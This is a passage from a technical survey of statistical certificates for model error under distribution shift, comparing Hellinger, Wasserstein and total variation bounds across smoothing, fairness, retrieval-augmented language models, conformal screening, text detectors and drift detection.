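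Limiting the change to each image helps only if the limit is small. Compared with random draws alone, a limit of 1 gave much larger certificates on MNIST, but a limit of 2 gave almost the same ones. Random label changes helped only in tasks with two classes, since the label is the only information about what the model should learn. The method also requires training thousands of models, which takes a lot of computation.

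### Noise and shifts of a whole population

The same comparison of matching parts gives a certificate for distribution shift. Let P and Q be two distributions of labelled data. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the inputs of both, then

H²(P + noise, Q + noise) ≤ W2²(P, Q) / 8σ².

The proof uses the optimal transport plan for W2, which pairs points z from P with points z′ from Q. The ground metric assigns infinite distance to points with different labels, so the two points in a pair have the same label.

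1. Draw a pair from the plan. Adding noise to z gives a sample from P + noise, and adding noise to z′ gives a sample from Q + noise.
2. Suppose that each noisy sample comes with a note of the pair it belongs to. The pairs are equally common on both sides, so the affinity is the average over pairs of exp(−d²/8σ²), where d is the distance between z and z′. H² is therefore the average of 1 − exp(−d²/8σ²).
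3. Now remove the notes. This is a form of processing, so H² cannot rise.
4. Since 1 − exp(−u) is never larger than u, H² is at most the average of d²/8σ², which is W2²/8σ².

Steps 2 and 3 prove that H² is jointly convex, a property that Rose and Oprea use for their random draws. Every f-divergence has this property.

If W2(P, Q) is at most 0.28σ, the Hellinger distance between the noisy distributions is at most 0.1. A network with a 5% error on noisy inputs from P then has an error of at most 12.9% on noisy inputs from Q. The developer doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or access to the network's internals, because the only information the bound uses about the network is its error on noisy test examples.

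The certificate applies to a model that predicts from one noisy copy of each input. A majority vote over 100 copies depends on all of them, and their Hellinger affinities multiply, so the same guarantee covers only a W2 shift of 0.028σ.

Step 3 gives a stronger result than the final inequality because 1 − exp(−d²/8σ²) never exceeds 1. If 1% of the inputs move an arbitrary distance, they add at most 0.01 to H², although they can make W2 arbitrarily large. If all the other inputs drift by 0.2σ, H is at most 0.122, and the 5% error rises to at most 15.1%. A Hellinger bound on noisy inputs can therefore cover contamination and drift together, which neither the plain Hellinger ball nor the W2 ball does well.

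The noise has to be strong, however. In the simplified photographs with 3,072 independent pixel values, raising every value by 0.1 standard deviations gives a W2 distance of 5.5 pixel standard deviations. Reducing H to 0.1 would require noise with a standard deviation about 20 times that of the pixels, which would make the photographs unrecognisable.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines noise with a Wasserstein ball in another way. Its ball contains the shifted distributions that, after noise is added to their inputs, lie within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original distribution without noise. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure the resulting robustness directly because they do not know the shifted distribution precisely.

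### Noise in colour and brightness

A change in lighting affects every pixel, but a few numbers can describe it. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to those numbers instead of to the pixels. A colour shift has three, one each for red, green and blue. For example, the values (1, −1, 0) double the red, halve the green and leave the blue unchanged, and the image is then rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. The method requires that applying two shifts in a row be equivalent to applying one shift whose values are the sums of theirs.

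The distance between two images is then the size of the colour shift that turns one into the other, and W1 is the average of these distances over the population. Kumar and colleagues prove that the accuracy of a model that answers from one randomly shifted copy falls by at most

2Φ(W1/2σ) − 1,

which they write with the error function. For one pair of images, this is the total variation between the two noise distributions, which limits how much the average answer can change. The formula is concave in the distance, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, so the average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

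With σ = 1, an average colour shift of 0.2, such as 15% more red before rescaling, lowers accuracy by at most 8.0 percentage points. A shift of 1, such as twice as much red, lowers it by at most 38.3 points.

The Hellinger version can be tighter for accurate models. At a distance of 0.28σ, if a model's original error is 5%, the Hellinger version limits its error after the shift to 12.9%, compared with 16.1% for Kumar's formula. If the original error is 20%, Kumar's formula is tighter, with a limit of 31.1% compared with 32.4%. Kumar's formula also covers more shifts at the same radius, because it only requires W1 to be within that radius, and W1 is never larger than W2.

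The certificates were tested on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network. Computing one for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds, with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. For some transformations, such as hue shifts, the certified accuracy does not fall with distance. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so rotating it by a uniformly random angle gives the same distribution whatever the original hue. For colour shifts, using one randomly chosen colour channel gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% at every distance.

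For changes in brightness and saturation, drawing the noise uniformly between 0 and a number a ensures that accuracy falls by at most W1/a.

The theorem also covers attackers who choose how much to change each image, as long as the average change stays within the limit. Such an attacker can ignore images that are hard to disturb and concentrate on the easy ones. Certificates with the same radius for every image do not allow for this. In the experiments, the certified accuracy was well above the accuracy of an ordinary network under such an attack.

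Kumar and colleagues also apply the theorem to "unlearnable" data, photographs altered slightly so that models trained on them fail on normal photographs. Since the altered and normal photographs are close in W1, a model with noise added to its inputs that is accurate on the altered photographs must also be fairly accurate on the normal ones. This limits how well such alterations can protect data, although the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy.

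Kumar and colleagues reject KL and total variation as measures of distribution shift because, they argue, shifted data by definition do not overlap with the original data. That is too strong, since label shift changes only how common each class is, and their own proof uses total variation once the noise has made the distributions overlap. A more important restriction in practice is that a developer has to know the transformation in advance and describe it with a few numbers. They leave shifts in weather, user preferences and facial expressions to future work.

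## Which distance recent guarantees use, and why

Some researchers choose a distance because the shift they expect is small in it, and others because a step in their proof needs it. The reason matters to anyone who wants to reuse the guarantee, because a distance that shortens a proof can still be large for the shifts that occur in practice.

### A fairness certificate that splits the population

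In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues bound a model's loss on every fair population Q within Hellinger distance ρ of P. A population is fair here if the share of people with each correct label, called the base rate, is the same in every group, such as men and women. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans, the population is not fair.

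Kang and colleagues restrict Q in this way because two common fairness criteria otherwise conflict. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive answers equally often in each group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same correct label. If base rates differ between groups, even a perfect model violates demographic parity. On a fair population, where base rates are equal, a model whose error rate is at most ε for every combination of group and label meets both criteria to within ε.

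Their proof divides the population into one subpopulation for each combination of group and label. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of subpopulation i under P and Q, and let Aᵢ be the affinity between its two versions. Since the subpopulations do not overlap, the integral of √(pq) is a sum over them:

A = Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) · Aᵢ.

This turns a limit on the total shift into limits on the subpopulations' shares and on the shifts within them, so the loss can be bounded separately in each subpopulation.

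#### When only the shares change

If the people within each subpopulation stay the same, every Aᵢ is 1. In a fair population, the share of people who are in group s and have label y is k·r, where k is the group's share of the population and r is the base rate of the label. The certificate is the highest average loss these shares can produce while the affinity stays at or above 1 − ρ².

For example, suppose a loan model has these error rates, which average 5%:

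| Subpopulation | Share of test data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 30% | 2% |
| Group A, defaults | 20% | 6% |
| Group B, repays | 15% | 12% |
| Group B, defaults | 35% | 4% |

The fair population nearest to P has two equal groups, and 45% of each repay. Its Hellinger distance from P is 0.108, so no fair population lies within a smaller radius. Kang and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their certificate may not exist if the training data are far from fair.

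At ρ = 0.2, the worst fair population is 67% group B with a base rate of 59%, and the model's error is 7.0%. The general Hellinger certificate at this radius is 23.8%. Almost all of the improvement comes from keeping each subpopulation unchanged, because the worst case would be only 7.1% if the shares could also be unfair. The method can also limit how much the groups differ in size, and a maximum difference of ten percentage points lowers the worst case to 6.6%.

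Kang and colleagues state that this optimization is convex, but their printed objective multiplies the unknowns k and r, and such a product is generally not concave. Standard software could therefore stop at a peak below the true maximum and return a bound that is too small. With two groups and two labels there are only two free numbers, so a fine grid search solves the problem.

The error rate in each subpopulation does not change in this setting. The highest error rate, 12%, therefore already limits the violation of both fairness criteria on every fair population, at any distance from P. The certificate adds a limit on the average loss.

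#### When the people change too

In the more general setting, the mix of people within a subpopulation can also change. The proof applies the Gram bound to each subpopulation, using the mean and variance of its loss. The combined problem is not convex, so Kang and colleagues divide the possible values of k and r into small cells, solve a convex problem for each cell and take the largest result. With two groups, two labels and T intervals for each share, this means solving T² problems. None of them involves the network, which can be a black box.

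"Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition" tests small networks on six datasets (Adult, Compas, Health, Law School, Crime and German). Each setting compares the certificate with the actual losses on 30,000 random fair populations. When only the subpopulation shares changed, the highest losses usually came close to the certificate. The gap was wider in the general setting, which mixed in people with attributes that did not occur in P, and the paper attributes this to the Gram bound.

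They also compared their certificate with the Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues on artificial Gaussian data, where each Hellinger distance corresponds to one Wasserstein distance. The Hellinger certificate was much tighter, but the Wasserstein certificate also had to cover unfair populations and depended on a smoothness constant.

#### Does the choice of distance hold up?

Kang and colleagues justify using the Hellinger distance by noting that it ranges from 0 to 1, is an f-divergence and is connected to total variation. Total variation also has the first two properties. The connection lets a Hellinger certificate cover a total variation ball, but the resulting bound is much looser than a direct one. Every Q within total variation 0.01 of P lies within Hellinger distance 0.1 of P, and at that distance the certified error of the classifier with 5% error on P is 12.9%. A direct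 total variation certificate gives 6.0%.

The split into subpopulations does not require the Hellinger distance either, because KL and chi-squared also separate into a part for the subpopulations' shares and a part for each subpopulation.

Their general experiment gives a better reason to use the Hellinger distance. It adds people who could not occur under P, which makes KL and chi-squared infinite. Total variation stays finite, but its certificate ignores the variance of the loss. The Hellinger distance also stays finite, and its certificate gives a smaller bound for a model whose loss varies little.

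### Language models that look up documents

*C-RAG* (Kang et al., 2024) certifies the risk of language models that retrieve documents before answering. It defines risk as 1 minus the ROUGE-L score, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference text. The developer chooses how many examples the model retrieves, how many answers it generates and how similar those answers may be. C-RAG then computes the Gram bound from the mean and variance of the risk on calibration data.

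The choice of distance here comes from the proof. According to the researchers, earlier guarantees under shift covered only reweighted data and monotone risks, which always move in the same direction as a setting changes. Generating more answers can only lower the risk, because only the best answer counts, but retrieving more documents could raise or lower it. The Gram bound applies to any bounded risk, including ones that aren't monotone. The researchers' stated reasons are two of those in the fairness paper, the properties of f-divergences and the connection to total variation.

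The shift theorem needs two corrections before use. As printed, it states that the risk of a single answer stays below the bound with 90% probability when δ = 0.1, but the formula bounds only the average risk. For example, if 30% of answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the bound approaches 0.3 with plenty of data and no shift, but 30% of answers exceed it.

The formula also corrects for sampling error more times than necessary. After bounding the average risk under Q, it adds one margin to cover a hypothetical sample from Q and another to get back to the average. With 1,000 calibration examples, an average risk of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.14 and ρ = 0.1, the formula as printed gives a certificate of about 0.51. Stopping after the first step gives 0.42, which is also valid.

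The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a collection of over 6 million documents and four text-generation datasets: AESLC, CommonGen, DART and E2E. The researchers created shifts by reweighting existing examples and computed the Hellinger distance from the old and new weights. The observed risks stayed below the bounds, which rose roughly linearly with ρ and remained informative up to ρ = 0.2.

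These tests cover only part of what the certificate allows. A ball of radius 0.2 permits up to 7.8% of questions to be of a kind absent from calibration, such as questions about a new product. Reweighting cannot produce such questions. For the shifts in the experiments, KL and chi-squared would also have been finite.

### Missed answers and total variation

Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can change between two distributions. In conformal prediction, the relevant event is a miss, where the prediction set excludes the right answer. If a fixed cutoff gives a miss with probability α under P, it gives one with probability at most α + TV(P, Q) under Q. Total variation is therefore the natural distance for the proof, whatever shift the developer expects.

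Barber and colleagues proved a finer version in 2023. According to the summary in *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026), the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of total variation terms. Each term measures how much swapping one calibration example with the test example changes the distribution of all the scores. If data drift over time, a developer can give older examples less weight so that their larger terms count for less.

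Hasan applies the simpler form, α + TV, to companies that synthesise DNA to order and must recognise requests for toxins. They usually compare the requested sequence with lists of known hazards. To test what happens when a toxin comes from a family of organisms absent from the list, he removed one of ten families at a time, calibrated a cutoff on the remaining toxins and tested it on the removed family.

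With sequence similarity alone, the calibration procedure could keep misses of the new toxins below 5% only by setting the cutoff so low that it flagged every harmless protein. Hasan then added two signals based on the protein's written description: a hazard score from five language models and a measure of similarity to descriptions of known toxins. The combined system missed none of the 138 test toxins. It raised no false alarms for nine of the ten families and flagged 1 of 20 harmless proteins for the tenth.

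The certificate is much weaker than these results. The measured total variation between calibration and test scores ranged from 0.193 to 0.444, so with α = 5% the certified miss rate was between 24.3% and 49.4%, mostly because of the shift. The samples are too small for the observed zeros to show that the certificate is this loose. For the family with only five test toxins, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

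Some of the measured shift may also be noise from small samples, since the five largest values all come from families with at most 13 test toxins. Hasan describes his estimate, which compares two histograms, as a coarse approximation and not an upper bound, so the certified numbers are only estimates of a guarantee.

Hasan concludes that a lack of calibration data is the main obstacle to better certificates, but more data would only allow a smaller target α. With about 55 toxins for calibration, the procedure cannot certify a target below 1.77%, and a target of 0.1% would take at least 999 toxins. Collecting more examples of other families does not reduce the shift to an unfamiliar one, and if that shift stays at 0.193, the certified miss rate remains above 19% even with unlimited calibration data.

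A Hellinger certificate might have helped, depending on the type of shift. A total variation of 0.193 is compatible with Hellinger distances from 0.137 to 0.44. If the miss rate was 5% before the shift, the angle formula limits it to 16.6% afterwards at a distance of 0.137, and to 57% at 0.44. Moderate changes in how often common scores occur give distances near the lower end, while scores that had not occurred before give distances near the upper end. Hasan could compute both total variation and Hellinger distance from the same histograms, though the estimates would be equally rough.

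### Reweighting when the shift is known

A developer who knows the new distribution does not need a ball. If w = q/p is the density ratio, then

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w · ℓ],

so the average loss under Q equals a weighted average under P. If pneumonia becomes 50 times as common, each sick patient in the calibration data simply counts 50 times. Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, because no weight can make up for a kind of example that the data lack.

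Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, use this identity to choose a setting whose average loss under Q stays near a target α. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from misses to other bounded losses, and most versions need the loss to fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious. Aldirawi and colleagues drop that requirement, but the average loss can then exceed the target by a margin that depends on the number of candidate settings. Without shift, the margin is 1.8 percentage points for 100 settings, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1.

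Shift multiplies the margin by W, the largest possible weight. In the pneumonia example, W is 50, so the margin grows to 89 percentage points and the guarantee is practically useless. Restoring the old margin would take 2,500 times as many examples. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that large ratios may require larger samples. Their experiments, on artificial data and on object detection in photographs, involve no shift.

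*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) also assumes known weights, but its margin depends on the sum of the squared weights instead of the largest weight. In the pneumonia example, the average squared weight is 3.4 (1 plus the chi-squared divergence of 2.40), so the margin is only about √3.4 ≈ 1.8 times as large as it would be if all weights were 1. With 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the margin is about 4 to 6 percentage points, provided the developer tunes the formula for roughly this sample size. However, only about ten of those examples are sick patients, and they have to represent 5% of the new population.

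Hultberg and colleagues designed their guarantee for calibration data that keep accumulating. With 500 examples and a target of 10%, an ordinary conformal method has a 48% chance of choosing a cutoff that misses more than 10% of the time. Methods that correct for this at one sample size can still fail at another. With probability 1 − δ, their margin keeps the true risk below the target at every sample size simultaneously. It shrinks like √(ln ln n / n), and they prove that no valid margin of this kind can shrink faster. The guarantee requires a monotone loss.

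#### If the weights are only estimates

Both guarantees assume that the developer knows the ratio exactly. This is plausible for a change in class frequencies that a hospital can count, but not for a change in photographs or questions to a chatbot. Both papers leave a guarantee with estimated weights to future work.

Aldirawi and colleagues do bound the error for one fixed setting. If the estimated weights are ŵ and the loss is at most B, the error in the average loss is at most B times the average of |ŵ − w| under P. When the estimated weights average 1, they define a distribution Q̂, and the average of |ŵ − w| is twice the total variation between Q̂ and Q. The actual error is then at most B · TV(Q̂, Q), half their bound, because weights that are too high in one place must be offset by weights that are too low elsewhere.

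A certificate therefore still needs a distance after reweighting, but the radius can be much smaller because it has to cover only the error in the estimated shift. A developer could also centre a Hellinger ball on Q̂ and apply the Gram bound to the reweighted losses, as long as the sampling margins account for the weights.

### Movement in the hidden states of a text detector

Wasserstein distance needs a meaningful distance between individual examples, and text has no obvious one. But language models turn text into vectors, which *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) uses to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. It feeds the text into a fixed language model and adds one learned vector to the model's internal states, which separates the two kinds of text more clearly. It then projects the resulting vector onto a fixed direction to get a score, and flags the text if the score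 exceeds a cutoff.

Without shift, the guarantee controls how often the detector flags human writing. If n human texts set the cutoff, the true false alarm rate differs from the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) + 1/n, with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.4 percentage points. The analysis also bounds both false alarms and missed machine text under a Wasserstein perturbation of a given size. Both errors can increase as the perturbation grows.

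Wasserstein distance is convenient here because the score is a linear projection. Moving a vector by a distance d changes the score by at most d times the length of the direction vector. The bound requires the Lipschitz constant of the whole network only if the movement is measured between texts rather than between the final vectors.

Limiting how far scores move still does not directly limit false alarms, because the decision changes abruptly at the cutoff, as it did for the image brightness classifier. If human scores have density g just below the cutoff and the shift moves scores by ε on average, the false alarm rate can rise by up to √(2gε).

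The experiments shifted the data by changing the text generator and by deliberately rewriting the texts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector recognised 96.7% of unaltered machine text. It recognised 84.9% after paraphrasing with the tool DIPPER, 67.3% after translation into another language and back, and 23.6% after a language model polished the text. Rewriting can change every text at once, so a distance that measures how far texts move fits it better than one that measures how their probabilities change. But the drop after polishing shows that the movement need not be small.

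A Hellinger certificate would apply to the same detector without any assumption about its vectors. If 1% of human texts trigger a false alarm under P, at most 5.7% do so in any population of human texts within Hellinger distance 0.1 of P. Such a certificate suits a change in the mix of essays and reviews. It would be of little use if every author switched to a new spelling checker, because the texts written before and after the switch might hardly overlap.

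## Estimating how far the data have shifted

To apply a Hellinger certificate, a developer needs an upper bound on H(P, Q), but often has only a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new environment.

### Counting classes

H is easy to estimate under label shift because it depends only on the class frequencies. Suppose a hospital counts 10 pneumonia cases among 10,000 patients before an outbreak and 500 among 10,000 during it. The observed frequencies give H ≈ 0.137. With 95% joint confidence, exact binomial limits give a true rate of at least 0.048% before the outbreak and at most 5.4% during it, so H is at most 0.151. Using this upper limit instead of the observed value raises the certified error of the classifier with 5% error from 16.6% to 18.1%.

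With more classes, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) supplies a general margin. For K classes and n examples, the Hellinger distance between the observed and true frequencies is below

√((2K + 3.5 ln(1/δ)) / n)

except with probability 2δ. For 10 classes, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.057. The typical distance is only about √((K − 1)/8n) ≈ 0.011, so the margin is cautious. With 1,000 classes the typical distance grows to 0.11, and two samples of 10,000 from the same population look about 0.16 apart.

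Lipton and colleagues estimate the class frequencies from the classifier's predictions, so the hospital does not have to diagnose the new patients. If a detector flags 90% of sick and 10% of healthy patients in the test data, and now flags 14% of the new patients, then (14 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 5% of them are sick. The calculation assumes label shift, so the answer may be wrong if the hospital has also replaced its X-ray machine.

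### Estimators for unknown densities

For images or text, H depends on unknown densities. A developer with enough labelled examples from Q can measure the new error directly, so estimating H is mainly useful when the new data have no labels. Estimating it without labels requires an assumption about them, such as covariate shift, under which H between the joint distributions equals H between the input distributions. In 2022, Weber and colleagues called this estimation "largely an open problem".

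Neural estimators rewrite H² as a maximisation:

H² = ½ · max over functions f < 1 of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f/(1 − f)]).

The best f is 1 − √(q/p). The estimator replaces f with a neural network and both averages with sample averages, then trains the network to maximize the result. It keeps the network's output below 1 because f/(1 − f) grows without limit as f approaches 1. This variational approach goes back at least to *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008).

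*Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences* (2021), which Weber and colleagues cite, gives an early guarantee for such a network, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) for n samples. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021) improved this to d^1.5/√n for inputs with d dimensions, provided the network grows with the sample size. Halving the error then takes 4 times the data instead of 16. The result needs densities with about d/2 + 3 derivatives and a density ratio with a known kind of bound. The guaranteed rate is much slower for Gaussians, whose support is unbounded.

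The table shows what the formula requires for an error of 0.01 in H², which is as large as H² itself at a radius of 0.1. It assumes that the formula's unknown leading constant is 1, which is probably optimistic.

| Dimensions | Derivatives needed | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 million |
| 768 (a typical text embedding) | 387 | 4.5 trillion |
| 3,072 (a small colour photograph) | 1,539 | 290 trillion |

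A network might do far better on real data, but the guarantee would not reveal it.

Nearest-neighbour estimators approximate the density ratio q/p at a point by (r_P/r_Q)^d, where r_P and r_Q are the distances to its k-th neighbours in equally large samples from P and Q. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1% error in one distance changes this estimate by a factor of about 10¹³. *Ensemble Estimation of Distributional Functionals via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2017) combines several such estimates with optimised weights and reaches an error of order 1/√n, but only if the densities have more than d/2 derivatives.

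Newer methods have not removed these limits. In *Empirical Squared Hellinger Distance Estimator*, Ding and Mullhaupt (2023) use cumulative distributions instead of densities and illustrate the method on one-dimensional data. The kernel estimator in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) converges for the common smooth f-divergences if the density ratio stays between two positive bounds.

That condition excludes new kinds of data, which a Hellinger ball allows. Sreekumar and Goldfeld's guarantee for H² excludes them as well.

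### Classifiers that separate old data from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell whether an example came from P or Q. If it is right 60% of the time on an equal mix, total variation is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so H is at least 0.142. With 2,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality lowers this bound to H ≥ 0.103 at 95% confidence, which is still enough to show that a certificate with radius 0.1 does not apply.

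The classifier gives no upper limit on the total variation distance, because a better one might separate the data more accurately. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess risk, the gap between its error and the lowest possible error. If the classifier is right 60% of the time and the best possible one would be right 70% of the time, the estimate is 0.2 but the true distance is 0.4. Nobody knows the lowest possible error for photographs, so the shortfall can't be calculated.

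*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) uses the classifier's score at different cutoffs instead of its yes-or-no answer, which helps with contamination. If 1% of the new data are of a new kind, the best classifier is right only 50.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. But a high cutoff may isolate the new kind, and finding 100 such examples among 10,000 new ones and none among 10,000 old ones is clear evidence of a shift.

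The neural formula for H² also gives a lower bound, since any f below 1 gives a value no larger than H². *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) uses this kind of bound to evaluate graph generators, scoring each by how well a classifier separates its graphs from real ones.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower confidence limit on KL can't be large if it must hold for every distribution, because events too rare to appear in the sample can dominate KL. The Hellinger distance H doesn't have this problem, since its lower limit approaches 1 as the samples grow if a classifier separates them perfectly.

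### Why a sample cannot prove that H is small

Suppose a computer stores a trillion photographs from one camera and shows a developer 10,000 of them at random. The sample will almost certainly contain no repeats, so it will look exactly like 10,000 new photographs from the camera. Yet H between the stored list and the camera's continuous distribution is 1, so an upper limit on H that is valid for every distribution has to be 1 in this case, with the promised confidence. Because the two samples look alike, the limit also has to be 1 when the photographs are new ones from the unchanged camera and H is 0.

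*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) considers upper confidence limits on total variation distance (TV) that hold without assumptions about the distributions. It proves that any such limit, at confidence level 1 − α, equals 1 with probability at least 1 − α whenever no single value has positive probability under both distributions. This is true even in one dimension and for any sample size. The same result holds for the Hellinger distance H because TV ≤ H√(2 − H²), so an upper limit below 1 on H would give one below 1 on TV.

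When data have finitely many possible values, samples can give an upper limit on the shift, but the number needed depends on the question. Testing whether a distribution equals a known one takes about √K samples for K possible values, according to *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021). Hore and Barber cite about K^(2/3) samples for testing whether two sampled distributions are equal, and more than K/log K for estimating how far apart they are. For a billion possible texts, these counts are roughly 32,000, 1 million and 48 million, up to constants. A certificate with a positive radius requires *tolerant* testing, which means distinguishing "at most this far apart" from "at least that far apart". According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), tolerant testing of two sampled distributions takes about K/log K samples even if "close" has the strict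 meaning of a small chi-squared divergence.

#### Blurring both samples

Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same random noise to both samples and bound the total variation between the noisy distributions. This "blurred" distance is never larger than the original one and approaches it as the noise shrinks. Their upper limit is the blurred distance between the two samples plus

√(½ ln(1/α) · (1/n + 1/m)),

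which is 0.017 for two samples of 10,000 at 95% confidence. It needs no assumption about P or Q. The list of photographs no longer causes trouble, because noise smears each entry over its surroundings.

A model that uses randomized smoothing receives these noisy inputs, so the distance between the blurred distributions limits how much the frequency of any answer can change. Bounding its error also requires labels, because two images with different labels can produce the same noisy copy.

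High dimension narrows the useful range of noise levels. For inputs spread through a ball of radius 1, Hore and Barber prove that the upper limit stays near 1 if the noise is too weak, even when P = Q. If the noise has standard deviation h much larger than 1, the blurred distance is at most 0.8/h for any P and Q, so the result is valid but nearly uninformative. The range between these extremes is wide in few dimensions but much narrower once the number of dimensions is large compared with ln n. This narrowing depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. In their simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 samples from each distribution, the method separated shifted from unshifted data when almost all the variation lay along one direction, but not when it was spread over all 20.

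### Distances between features

Developers often measure shift on a few features, or on an embedding, the vector that a network computes from an input. By the data-processing inequality, H between the feature distributions is at most H between the input distributions, so a small value on the features does not prove that Q lies in the ball. Hasan's histogram estimates in DNA screening have the same limitation because they compare only calibration scores.

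A certificate can use a feature distance if the developer compares features and labels jointly. Without labels, the distance can be badly misleading. In the coloured-digit test, for example, a classifier might retain only an image's colour. If half the digits are green and half red both before and after the colours swap, the distribution of this feature stays the same and H between the features is 0, but the classifier's error rises from 0 to 100%. The embedding has discarded the digit's shape, which would have revealed the problem.

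### Wasserstein distance between embeddings

If a model ends in a linear layer, the developer can compute the Lipschitz constant K of that layer alone, which is much easier than computing it for the whole network. The average loss then rises by at most K times the W1 distance between the embeddings of the original and shifted data, provided the transport plan pairs only examples with the same label.

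Samples can give an upper limit on W1, but not on H. On average, W1 between two samples is at least as large as W1 between the populations. If all embeddings lie in a region of diameter D, adding 0.017 · D to W1 between two samples of 10,000 gives an upper limit on the population W1 with 95% confidence, by the same argument that Hore and Barber use. The list of a trillion photographs is not a counterexample because it is close to the camera's distribution in W1.

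The sampling error of an estimated Wasserstein distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. In the simplified model of photographs with 3,072 independent pixel values, two typical photographs are 78σ apart. With 10,000 photographs in each sample, even the nearest counterpart is about 75σ away. The estimated distance between two samples from the same population is therefore at least about 75σ, far more than the 5.5σ shift from a small rise in every pixel value. If the loss rises by up to 0.01 per σ, the developer has to certify a loss increase of 0.75 instead of 0.055.

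Measuring W1 in fewer dimensions would reduce the error. The loss of a linear layer with ten classes depends on the embedding only through ten scores, so the developer can measure W1 between the scores instead of between the embeddings. In ten dimensions, the scale of the error for 10,000 examples is 0.4 instead of nearly 1. That is still large, and the developer would still need labels.

### How many examples reveal a shift

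A radius is easier to interpret as the number of examples needed to notice the shift. Suppose that someone knows both P and Q exactly and sees n examples, all from one of them. Before seeing the data, each is equally likely. The best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TVₙ)/2, where TVₙ is the total variation between groups of n examples. Since affinities multiply, the relations between H and total variation give

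1 − (1 − H²)ⁿ ≤ TVₙ ≤ √(1 − (1 − H²)²ⁿ).

To be right 95% of the time, the guesser needs TVₙ = 0.9. The upper bound shows how many examples are necessary for this, and the lower bound shows how many are always enough.

| H | Necessary | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,304 | 23,025 |
| 0.05 | 332 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 25 |

Both numbers grow like 1/H². At H = 0.1, the exact number is 115 if 2% of the data are of a new kind and 135 if a Gaussian mean moves by 0.28σ. *Degree Sequence Reconstruction from Subgraph Traces* (2026) uses the same argument to show that some graphs are hard to tell apart when only random fragments of them are observed. For these graphs, H² is at most of order 1/N², where N is a size parameter, so the number of samples has to grow at least like N².

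An ideal observer would therefore need at least 83 examples to notice a shift within a radius of 0.1, and at most 230 to notice one outside it. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day could in principle detect shifts much smaller than 0.1. But the ideal observer knows Q, while the developer must look for a difference without knowing its form. Finding no difference in 10,000 examples does not prove that H is below 0.1, as the list of photographs shows.

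### Drift detectors

Drift detectors watch a stream of incoming data and raise an alarm when it changes. Ditzler and Polikar (2011), in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, compare histograms. Their method works on batches of unlabelled data:

1. Use the first batch as the baseline.
2. When a new batch of N examples arrives, draw a histogram of every feature, for the batch and for the baseline, with about √N bins.
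3. Compute the Hellinger distance between the two histograms of each feature and average the distances over all features.
4. Subtract the average distance found for the previous batch. The result is the change in distance.
5. Compare the size of this change with a threshold, which is the mean size of the changes since the last alarm plus a chosen number of standard deviations. A variant sets the margin with a t-test.
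6. If the change exceeds the threshold, raise an alarm and make the new batch the baseline. Otherwise, add the batch to the baseline.

The threshold adapts to the data because the measured distance is never zero in practice. For two batches of 1,000 examples from the same population, with 31 bins per feature, sampling error alone gives a distance of about 0.087. Using this number as an estimate of ρ would use up most of a radius of 0.1 even though the data had not shifted.

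An alarm is evidence that the data have changed, but the data can also change without an alarm. The method compares each feature separately, so it can miss a change in how features are related. For example, if two sensors each read "high" half the time, and they always agreed before but now always disagree, their histograms remain the same although H between the joint distributions is 1. The detector can also miss a slow drift. If the distance grows by the same amount with every batch, no single change exceeds the average change, and the drifting batches are added to the baseline.

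An alarm can still show that a certificate no longer applies. Suppose the developer finds in fresh data that the share of inputs with one feature above a fixed value has risen from 20% to 40%. Apart from sampling error, the Hellinger distance H is then at least 0.156, which is outside a certified radius of 0.1.

### Larger distances and smaller losses

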